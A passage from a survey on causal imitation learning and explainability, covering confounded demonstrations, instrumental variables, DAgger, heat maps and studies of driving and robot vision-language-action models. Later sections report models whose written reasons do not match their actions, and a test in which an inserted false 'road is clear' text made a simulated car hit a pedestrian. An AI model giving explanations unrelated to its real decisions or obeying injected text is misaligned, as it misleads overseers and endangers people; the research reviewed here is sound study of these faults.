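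$$X \leftarrow O \rightarrow W \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y.$$

The braking car in the left-hand lane misled the highway policy in the same way.

The single-step π-backdoor criterion covers one action, but a maze takes hundreds, and the result depends on all of them together. The sequential version checks each action $X_t$ in a diagram $\mathcal{G}'_t$, redrawn so that every later action follows the learner's policy instead of the demonstrator's. The inputs $Z_t$ pass if

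$$(X_t \perp Y \mid Z_t)_{(\mathcal{G}'_t)_{\underline{X_t}}} \quad \text{or} \quad X_t \notin An(Y)_{\mathcal{G}'_t}.$$

The underlining again means erasing the arrows that leave the action, and $An(Y)$ contains everything that influences the result, directly or indirectly. Each action must therefore either have inputs that block every misleading association between it and the result, or have no effect on the result.

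For the ant, this analysis keeps the position, joint angles and velocities as inputs and drops the compass. The task does not strictly meet the criterion, because the demonstrator relied on a heading that the learner never receives. The team still uses the remaining inputs, arguing that they contain enough information to navigate. The ant results therefore show how well an approximation works when the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

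The criterion is also slow to apply to long tasks. A diagram of 2,000 steps took more than four hours to process, and the list of inputs grows with every step. The team's shortcut assumes that hidden influences reach back at most $k$ steps and that the same arrows recur at every step. The computer then solves a diagram of only $k+1$ steps, which takes seconds, and reuses the answer as a sliding window over the last $k$ steps. The team proves that this is correct if both assumptions hold, but a floor that slowly became more slippery could violate them. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

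### Practising in the maze

Better inputs don't stop a clone's small errors from building up. Without the compass, plain cloning reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, where one takes about 700. The ant followed the demonstrator's path at first, then drifted off it and could not get back.

The team's two new algorithms let the learner practise in the simulator. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the learner takes itself. It then learns the value of taking action $x$ with inputs $z$. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, this value should satisfy

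$$Q(z,x) = r + \gamma V(z'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $z'$ the next inputs, $V$ their value and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1. An ant that has strayed earns nothing at once, but a step back towards the demonstrator's path has a high value because of the rewards available there. Causal IQ-Learn sets no rewards in advance. It looks for values that are consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour, and these imply a reward of $Q(z,x) - \gamma V(z')$.

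The team also tested a humanoid robot in mazes shaken by tremors. The demonstrator had access to the speed of the robot's centre of mass, while the learner had only a vibration sensor that the tremors disturbed. The table shows how often each system reached the goal after the wind or tremors changed.

| Task | Demonstrator | Plain cloning, safe inputs | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using the disturbed sensor |
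|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The team reports that the new methods averaged about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate. The totals over the four tasks match this, at 91% for Causal SQIL and 90% for Causal IQ-Learn, compared with 74% for plain cloning with the same inputs. On individual tasks, the new methods ranged from 43% to 114%. The demonstrator is a modest standard because it could not see the wind either and reached the goal in the large ant maze only a little more than half the time. In the large humanoid maze, all the success rates are too low to rank the methods.

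Practice in the simulator accounts for at least part of the new algorithms' gain over cloning. They could take up to two million steps there during training, or 2,000 full-length runs of the ant maze, while the cloned policy took none. Few owners of a real robot could run that many trials. Even with this practice, the algorithms never reached the goal in either ant maze after the wind changed if their inputs included the compass. During training, these versions had scored about as well as the causal ones because the wind was still the same as in the demonstrations.

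Leaving out the compass makes sense only if it is badly wrong. When the team reduced the disturbance to 15% of full strength, ordinary SQIL reached the goal in 80.2% of medium-maze runs with the compass, close to Causal SQIL's 86.5% without it. The compass also helped GAIL, an older method that trains the learner to behave so that a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL succeeded in 80.5% of runs with the compass and 76.6% without it. At half strength, ordinary SQIL with the compass had a success rate of zero.

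### Combining two noisy clues

Discarding a noisy sensor also discards its information about the hidden variable. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) combine such a sensor with another imperfect clue about that variable, the previous recorded state.

In an invented example, a driver brakes at a bend only if the road is icy. Ice is present 10% of the time overall, but much more often in recordings of slow approaches, because drivers slow down for it. A clone trained on those recordings would learn to brake often on slow approaches. The recordings also include a traction warning that is right 90% of the time. An engineer splits the slow approaches into two groups by the car's speed a little earlier. Among cars that had been going fast, the warning was on in 26% of cases and the driver braked in 20%. Among cars that had been going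 slowly, the figures were 74% and 80%. A straight line through these two points rises by 1.25 percentage points of braking for each percentage point of warnings. Across all driving, the warning is on 18% of the time, and at 18% the line gives a braking rate of 10%, which is the true frequency of ice.

The general formula does the same with more categories:

$$P(A^{(s)}) = P_{A \mid Z,s}\,\bigl(P_{W \mid Z,s}\bigr)^{-1} P_W .$$

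$A^{(s)}$ is the action the demonstrator would take if someone set the current state to $s$. $Z$ is the previous state, $W$ is the noisy measurement, and each $P$ on the formula's right-hand side is a table of recorded frequencies. The formula requires the measurement's errors to be unrelated to the recorded states.

The CausIL method then chooses the most common action, which at this bend is not to brake. That would be right nine times in ten and wrong every time there was ice. CausIL is designed to stay stable when sensors change, but to do this it discards information about the individual case.

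Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on intensive-care records, with five vital signs as the recorded state and blood lactate as the hidden variable. The data did not include treatments, so they simulated the clinicians' decisions. When the lactate measurement became noisier or more biased after training, a clone that used the measurement made many more errors, while CausIL's error rate stayed stable. Because the researchers wrote the decision rule themselves, the test does not show whether real clinicians' decisions fit the method's assumptions.

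### Using the distant past to cancel noise

Some noise is hidden from both the learner and the demonstrator. Economists often deal with such noise by finding an instrumental variable, which shifts the quantity of interest but is unrelated to the noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change ticket prices, but they don't change how many people want to fly. Price changes caused by fuel therefore show how price affects sales.

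In imitation learning, the distant past can serve the same purpose as the fuel price. In the gusty-wind example, the log records the wind's push as part of the driver's steering. Suppose the driver always intends to correct half of the car's drift. A gust moves the car 10 centimetres and also adds 10 centimetres to the next recorded movement. In the table, positive numbers mean left, and the four cases are equally common.

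| Position before the gust | Direction of gust | Drift now (cm) | Intended movement (cm) | Recorded movement (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 30 | −15 | −5 |
| Left | Right | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| Right | Left | −10 | 5 | 15 |
| Right | Right | −30 | 15 | 5 |

The best-fitting straight line through the recorded movements corrects only 30% of the drift. But the car's position before the gust is unrelated to the gust's direction, so averaging over cars that started on the same side cancels the noise. Cars that started on the left have an average drift of 20 and an average recorded movement of −10, which gives the correct figure of 50%.

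Shao and colleagues turn this idea into a condition on the policy $\pi_h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything recorded up to now, and $h_{t-k}$ is everything recorded up to $k$ steps ago, where $k$ must be large enough that the noise now is unrelated to the noise $k$ steps ago. For any $h_{t-k}$, the policy's actions must match the recorded actions on average, though individual actions can differ. In the table, correcting half the drift gives an average error of −10 − (−10) = 0 for cars that started on the left. The clone's rule corrects 30% and gives −10 − (−6) = −4, so it fails the condition.

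Their algorithm, DML-IL, works in these steps:

1. The engineer chooses $k$.
2. A first network learns to continue a recording: given the history up to $k$ steps ago, it generates a plausible version of the steps since then.
3. A second network, the policy, learns to predict the next action from these generated histories.

A generated history is consistent with the distant past but does not contain the gust that affected the real car, so a policy trained on it cannot learn to copy the gust's effect, whereas an ordinary clone does. The finished policy still receives the real history because it needs clues to what the demonstrator knew. For example, past ticket prices can reveal the season.

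Shao and colleagues trained policies on 40 recordings of 500 steps each in a simulated ticket market. Cloning scored close to a random policy, with or without the history. ResiduIL, an earlier method that also uses instruments but does not try to infer what the demonstrator knew, did clearly better. DML-IL came closest to the demonstrator. It also did best with three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed known only to the demonstrator. Its lead shrank as the noise lasted longer. With $k = 20$ in the ticket market, it did no better than ResiduIL, because demand changed about every 30 steps and prices from 20 steps earlier contained little information about current demand.

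The method's theoretical limit shows what more data can fix. If the demonstrator's expected total reward is $J(\pi_E)$ and the learner's is $J(\hat\pi_h)$, then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi_h) \leq T^2\bigl(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta\bigr).$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the error left after training, $\nu$ the weakness of the instrument, and $c$ a measure of how the noise spreads errors. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$, but not $\delta$, which measures how much of the demonstrator's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. The limit is too loose to certify performance on a long task. With 500 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 5,000 points even after perfect training. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is only 500.

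### How long does the noise last?

If $k$ is too small, the same noise affects both the distant past and the present, so the distant past is no longer a valid instrument. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* that earlier methods, which assumed that a disturbance affects two successive actions, became much less accurate when it affected three.

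Zeng and colleagues propose a test for candidate instruments. They fit a policy with the candidate, subtract its output from the recorded actions, and check whether the remainder is statistically independent of the candidate. Fitting makes the average remainder zero whether or not the candidate is valid, so the test checks for subtler patterns. If all relationships are linear and all noise follows a bell curve, no such patterns exist and every candidate passes. In three simulated tasks, the test identified the right instrument in more than 80% of cases when there were enough recordings.

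Shao and colleagues admit that data generally cannot confirm the value of $k$. The test helps with this weakness, but not with their assumption that noise is simply added to the action. They warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare, where a hidden condition may change how a doctor responds to everything else.

### Inferring what the demonstrator knew

History can mislead a learner even when the demonstrator's actions contain no such noise. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, even where the ice is invisible. In recordings of these drivers, a high speed is evidence that there is no ice. A self-driving car without the forecast could learn this and treat its own high speed as the same evidence. The result can look like the copycat problem,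 but here the recorded actions contain real information about the road, which is lost once the car chooses the actions itself.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden condition, such as ice. A clone with access to the history in effect estimates it by

$$\Pr(\theta \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \Pr(\theta)\;\prod_{i<t}\pi_E(a_i \mid s_i,\theta)\;\prod_{i<t}\Pr(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,\theta).$$

The first product treats each past action as a choice by someone who knew $\theta$. It must be dropped when the learner chose the actions itself, which leaves only the evidence from their consequences, such as how far the car slid after braking.

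A game with five levers shows the size of the error. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which lever is the good one and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the learner pulls a lever at random and wins nothing, that lever is a third as likely as any other to be the good one. The clone's formula makes it twice as likely, because it treats the pull as if the demonstrator had made it, and the demonstrator usually chooses the good lever. In tests, the clone tended to keep pulling whichever lever it had happened to pull first.

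Vuorio and colleagues first let the learner explore. Since the learner doesn't know the hidden condition $\theta$, its actions contain no hints about it, and a network trained on these runs can infer $\theta$ only from the actions' consequences. The researchers then use this network to estimate $\theta$ in each demonstration, and train a policy to imitate the demonstrator with the estimate as an extra input. When the policy runs, it updates the estimate after every step.

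The method clearly beat cloning on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft whose engine controls might be swapped, running at an unknown speed, and walking to an unknown goal. It assumes that the hidden condition stays the same throughout a run, so it would not suit a road with occasional patches of ice. It also needs exploration, which on a real icy road means letting a partly trained policy skid.

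### Asking the demonstrator again

A demonstrator who is still available can correct the learner directly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard procedure, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), in 2011. The learner acts, and the demonstrator states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The engineer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

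In the icy-road example, the learner will sometimes drive fast on ice, and a demonstrator who knows the forecast will answer "slow down". After enough of these corrections, the learner stops treating the car's own speed as evidence of a dry road and relies more on signs such as slipping wheels. The corrections also teach the learner to recover from its own mistakes, which the original recordings seldom show.

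Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger quickly came to perform nearly as well as a learner that had been told the hidden condition in all three of their simulated tasks. Their own method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third without querying the demonstrator further. The demonstrators were programs that could answer any number of questions. People are slower and more expensive, and they need access to the hidden variable when they answer. For example, a driver who reviews video at a desk cannot feel whether the tyres are gripping. In medicine, using DAgger would mean letting an unfinished policy treat patients so that doctors could correct it afterwards. Robot operators who take over just before a failure, as in Guo and colleagues' plug experiments, provide similar information with less work.

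### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can supply a valid instrument or answer the learner's questions, the learner can still prepare for the worst case consistent with the records. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, begins with a proof of how little this can guarantee.

The invented hospital that left severity out of its records illustrates their argument. Of 1,000 patients, clinicians treated 500, of whom 335 survived, and left 500 untreated, of whom 410 survived, for a total of 745 survivors. The records are consistent with an extreme case in which every treated patient would have died without treatment and every untreated patient would have died with it. In that case, treating everyone would leave 335 survivors and treating nobody would leave 410. A policy that does not use severity would leave between 335 and 410 survivors, whatever share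 of patients it treated, so it could not match the clinicians' 745.

The general bounds are

$$\tilde{R}(s,x)\,P(x \mid s) \;\leq\; R(s,x) \;\leq\; \tilde{R}(s,x)\,P(x \mid s) + P(\neg x \mid s),$$

where $R(s,x)$ is the true average result of action $x$ in situation $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\tilde{R}(s,x)$ is the recorded average, and $P(\neg x \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator did something else. Unlike the marginal sensitivity model, these bounds place no limit on the hidden variable's influence, so they are wide. Ruan and colleagues prove that the hospital's problem extends to tasks with many steps. If hidden variables affect both the results and the next situation, some mechanism consistent with the records makes every policy do worse than the demonstrator.

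A guarantee is sometimes possible when the hidden variable affects only the results of an action or only the next situation. Ruan and colleagues adapt GAIL to each case. If only the results are confounded, their algorithm CAIL-R weights each of the learner's steps by how often the demonstrator took that action in that situation. Rare actions earn less credit because the records contain the least information about their results. If only the next situation is confounded, CAIL-T trains the learner in the worst version of the environment that the bounds allow. In both cases, the policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator only if the calculated worst-case shortfall is zero or less. When the results are confounded, the shortfall for a single decision is always above zero, as the hospital example shows. Over many decisions, a learner can make up the difference by steering towards better situations.

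In a simulated car-following task where only the demonstrator knew about slippery roads, CAIL-R beat both plain cloning and GAIL. CAIL-T did best in a medical simulation based on MIMIC-III, where the hidden variables stood for facts such as a caregiver's experience. Each experiment showed a gain in average performance under one mechanism. Neither tested the worst case, although protection in the worst case is the reason to accept such a cautious policy.

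### Assumptions that the tests could not check

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers had written the hidden variable into a simulator and knew how it worked. The results show that the methods can succeed when their assumptions hold, but not how often the assumptions hold for real drivers or doctors.

A mistake in the diagram's arrows can undo the benefit. If the ant's demonstrator had also steered by the compass, dropping the compass would leave the wind's influence on both action and result uncontrolled, and keeping it would open the misleading path through the heading, so neither choice would meet the sequential criterion. The recordings alone might not reveal the mistake, because they omit the heading and the compass usually moves with the heading.

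These methods cannot recover every hidden variable. In the tail-light example, an unrecorded coin flip determined the right action. Earlier observations contain no information about the next flip, so neither instruments nor inference from consequences would help. With DAgger, the demonstrator would answer "brake" in half of the situations that look identical to the learner, and the answers would average out. The learner would keep scoring 0.5 until it had a camera that could see the light.

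## What explanations of a decision can and cannot reveal

Since no training method recovers every hidden variable, some faults will reach the finished system. A doctor or an engineer might catch one by finding out why the system made a particular decision. A post-hoc method can mark the inputs that influenced the decision. Designers can instead build a model simple enough for people to understand, and some newer models write out reasons before they act.

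### One braking decision explained three ways

The car-following log had a line with a speed of 25 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres, a closing rate of 2 metres per second, and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared. With suitable numbers, the hand-written rule from that example reproduces it:

$$a = 0.03(g - 2v) - 0.1c = 0.03(30 - 50) - 0.1 \times 2 = -0.8.$$

This model is readable, so its own formula explains the decision. The gap is 20 metres short of a two-second distance, which adds 0.6 to the braking, and the closing rate adds the other 0.2. The formula also shows what the car would do at any other speed.

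Suppose a neural network has learned to give the same outputs. Integrated gradients, a common method for marking influential inputs, compares the situation $x$ with a reference situation $x'$ and gives each input $j$ the score

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \pi\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs in the two situations. The user chooses the reference situation, and this choice affects the scores. In both rows of this table, the reference is a car at a steady two-second distance, where the output is zero.

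| Reference situation | Score for speed | Score for gap | Score for closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, 50 m gap | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 15 m/s, 30 m gap | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

The first row attributes most of the braking to a short gap and the second to a high speed. Both are right, because the car is too close for its speed, but someone who saw only one row might not realise that. For an image, such methods score every pixel, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map.

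A vision-language-action model might instead write "slow down because the car ahead is too close". This kind of explanation is the easiest to understand, but it alone does not show whether the network used that reason to decide how hard to brake.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Heat maps became popular partly because they seemed to expose false cues. In a famous demonstration from 2016, a heat map showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But the researchers had chosen the training pictures to produce this fault, so they already knew about the snow.

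In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

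When the tag was in the picture, the heat maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

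An engineer who suspects nothing will probably inspect ordinary images without the tag, where no map can highlight it. The maps might still look odd, since for three of the four methods, maps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak. This makes their conclusion that the maps gave no warning less certain. However, an engineer seldom has a sound copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between the maps would not reveal its cause.

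The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The team warned some participants about possible false cues. Besides heat maps, the team tried a method that scores concepts chosen by the user, such as "stripes", and one that lists the most influential training images.

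| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Based on median ratings, explanations made participants who had no warning somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The typical participant rejected it only when given both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores require the user to name the concept in advance, so they can confirm a suspicion but are unlikely to prompt one.

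*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues more optimistically that some post-hoc methods may detect false cues that were not known in advance. Researchers can use its measure to compare different kinds of explanation and help them choose between them. An engineer would still have to recognise the fault from the explanation.

### Doctors and biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In a survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Randomly selected clinicians also received explanations in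 the form of heat maps of the chest X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The loss was therefore about a fifth smaller with heat maps, but the 95% confidence interval for this benefit, from −2.7 to 7.2 points, includes zero. The clinicians judged written cases and no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than at work.

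The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with a sound model. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on whether explanations help clinicians is still poor.

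### Readable models or proven accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. She warns that the practice could cause catastrophic harm and recommends models that people can understand from the start. One of her arguments is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a patient cannot tell which group they are in.

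The philosopher Alex John London disagreed, at least for medicine, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about the body have also supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that hospitals may prefer a black box to a less accurate readable model if they use the black box only for tasks on which it has proved reliable.

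The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas AUROC measures how well a model ranks past patients. The pneumonia networks had the best AUROC but might still have sent patients with asthma home. London's argument therefore works best for a model that has done well in a trial of its actual use, and few of the clinical models described so far have been through such a trial.

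Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. The pneumonia research partly supports this. Caruana and colleagues' readable model was slightly more accurate than a random forest. But plain logistic regression, a simpler readable model, had done much worse than neural networks on an earlier data set, so avoiding a loss of accuracy took a more elaborate kind of readable model.

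Readable models are harder to build for images, because a formula with a million pixel values would be no easier to read than a network. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with stored examples and displays the matches. A person can see which examples the network used, although a black box still computes how similar they are. A hospital therefore has good reason to try a readable model first for tabular data, but for X-rays, testing probably offers more protection than readability.

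### Do a driving model's written reasons determine its path?

Vision-language-action models seem to offer a way round this dispute, because they keep the large network and add an explanation in ordinary language. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves performance but may not be faithful.

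A car that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slows down has not necessarily acted on the sentence. The camera image may have produced both the sentence and the braking, just as a brake pedal both slows a car and turns on the dashboard light. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by keeping the observation $o$ fixed, replacing the written reason $z$ with a different one, $z'$, and checking whether

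$$P(a \mid o, do(z)) = P(a \mid o, do(z')).$$

If the planned movement $a$ stays the same when the two reasons have opposite meanings, their meaning did not affect it.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) compared driving models trained with and without written reasoning. In closed-loop tests scored out of 100, the model with reasoning scored 92.4 and the one without scored 92.6. When the researchers replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.2. A model that wrote no reasoning and received no camera images scored 92.5, apparently by extending the car's recent movement along its route. Because a model could score this well without camera images, the test is a poor way to find out whether reasoning can help. The results do show that a good driving score is not evidence that a model uses the reasons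 it writes.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons written by four published driving models. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because any change of wording can slightly alter a network's output. The table gives the remaining change in the planned path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The last column covers unedited scenes where the model had written that it would move left or right.

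| Model | Reasons deleted | Stated decision rewritten | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA usually went where its text indicated, but deleting the text changed its path far more than rewriting the decision did. It also receives a navigation instruction, which may determine both the stated direction and the path. The two Alpamayo models, from the chip company Nvidia, responded more to a rewritten decision, but their stated direction predicted their path no better than a coin toss. Manalu and colleagues may have overcounted contradictions, because they judged direction by where the path ended, and a small move to the left on a bend to the right could count as one. Even so, the median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right"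 paths were only 1 centimetre apart.

The fourth model, ORION, shows why agreement between words and movement can mislead. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found that ORION's stated intentions matched its changes of speed better overall than those of the Alpamayo models. The team then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The effect did not depend on the text's meaning, since the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85.

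Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. When the Uber team inserted a false warning about a car on an empty road, the model had travelled 20 metres less after about six seconds. When the team inserted a false statement that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the inserted text. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nvidia trained the model on real roads, and the unfamiliar simulator probably made its vision less reliable, so the text may have less influence in normal use.

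*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the earlier model, describes reinforcement learning that made the written reasons consistent with the driving. According to Manalu and colleagues, the published version of that model lacks this training, while Alpamayo 1.5 has it. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more strongly to rewritten decisions, which suggests that the training helped with speed, though the newer model also had more data and a better underlying model. Its stated left and right moves remained unreliable.

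### When the written plan is better than the driving

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rare situations such as accidents and roadworks. The written and planned actions disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. This measure is strict, since one mismatch among several steering and speed actions was enough for a scene to count as a disagreement. On average, between 50% and 77% of the individual actions matched.

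The team then ignored each model's planned path and carried out its written actions instead, using a simple formula for vehicle movement. This raised the planning scores of eight models but lowered those of the two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor Alpamayo 2, by about 0.4 on a 10-point scale. The result bears on Rudin's claim about accuracy because the written actions are a plan that people can read.

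Hiding the written reasons from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that plans the path slightly improved the model's score. This fits Manalu and colleagues' finding that deleting the written decision hardly changes the path, although rewriting it does. The reasons usually repeat information the model has already extracted from the image, so they affect the path mainly when they contradict that information.

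Correcting mistaken reasons can therefore be useful. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to estimate, while Alpamayo 1.5 is still writing its reasoning, whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If it probably won't be, the network favours better words. The share of correct reasons, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Over 888 simulated drives, collisions fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. In the 300 drives where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the recorded route, they fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. This larger improvement is probably real. Drives selected because they went badly tend to go better on any second attempt, but picking the best of four complete reasons left the collision rate in those drives at 15.3%.

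Foutter and colleagues tried to connect a model's explanation to its decision during training. They reward the model when its description of the scene fits the image, its justification fits the description, and its decision and path fit the justification. They report that this improved consistency by 4% over the usual alignment method and made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in a scene. But they also prove that passing all these checks is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, so a model could write a consistent account and still choose its path in some other way.

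### Written reasons in robots and medicine

Karnik and colleagues applied the same correction to DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. The accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate did not improve (78.9% before and 78.3% after). When the uncorrected model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of those intentions may have referred to a later moment, so 9.0% probably understates how often the robot does what the model writes. But replacing the reasoning with gibberish gave a success rate of 90% in a set of 100 trials, compared with 86% for the original text.

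A robot's written reasoning matters more when nothing else identifies the task. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and found that, after a wrong instruction, correct written reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of lost success. In Karnik and colleagues' trials, the instruction was already correct. Written reasoning can therefore be decisive in one task and irrelevant in another, even for the same robot. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements a "faithfulness gap". It proposes generating several candidate movements and choosing one that fits the plan.

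There is less evidence than argument about what the explanations of clinical models reveal. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an opinion article on a Massachusetts General Hospital website, distinguishes problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps from those where writing reasons is a learned habit. A mysterious illness might require written steps, while an obvious abnormality on an X-ray would not. This distinction may explain some of the driving results, since a network can brake for a visible car without composing a sentence. OneVL, one of the driving models in Wagner and colleagues' study, plans its path from internal numbers while a separate component produces the text. But a hospital cannot tell from the text alone whether a model needed the steps it wrote.

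Hospitals should also distinguish between explanations that help doctors and explanations that accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed cases alone or with one of three formats of AI advice, including step-by-step reasoning. Such an experiment can identify which format leads to the most correct diagnoses, but it cannot show that the reasoning produced the AI's answer, because a sound medical argument would help a doctor even if the model had reached its conclusion from a mark on the scan. To test whether the reasoning produced the answer, researchers would have to edit the reasoning or the scan, as they have done with driving models.

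### Variables that no explanation can name

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model and its inputs. When the invented hospital's records omitted severity, a helpful treatment looked harmful. A readable model trained on those records would add 15 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk if the patient was treated. A post-hoc method would identify treatment as the input that raised the predicted risk, and a language model might write "withhold the treatment, because treated patients die more often". All three explanations would describe the model correctly but support the harmful policy of treating nobody.

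Better explanation methods cannot solve this problem. The second hospital, where the treatment really was harmful, had identical records, so the same training and the same method would give the same explanation there. Nobody could tell from that explanation that severity was the missing variable.

An explanation can still lead someone to suspect that a variable is missing. Doctors who saw the asthma rule could think of intensive care, which the model's inputs left out. If an explanation showed that a policy trained on drone footage braked only in response to the gap and the closing rate, a traffic engineer might ask about tail lights. In both cases, the person draws on their own knowledge to suggest the missing variable, and confirming its role requires a new measurement or a trial.

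## Reconstructing a decision after a crash or an injury

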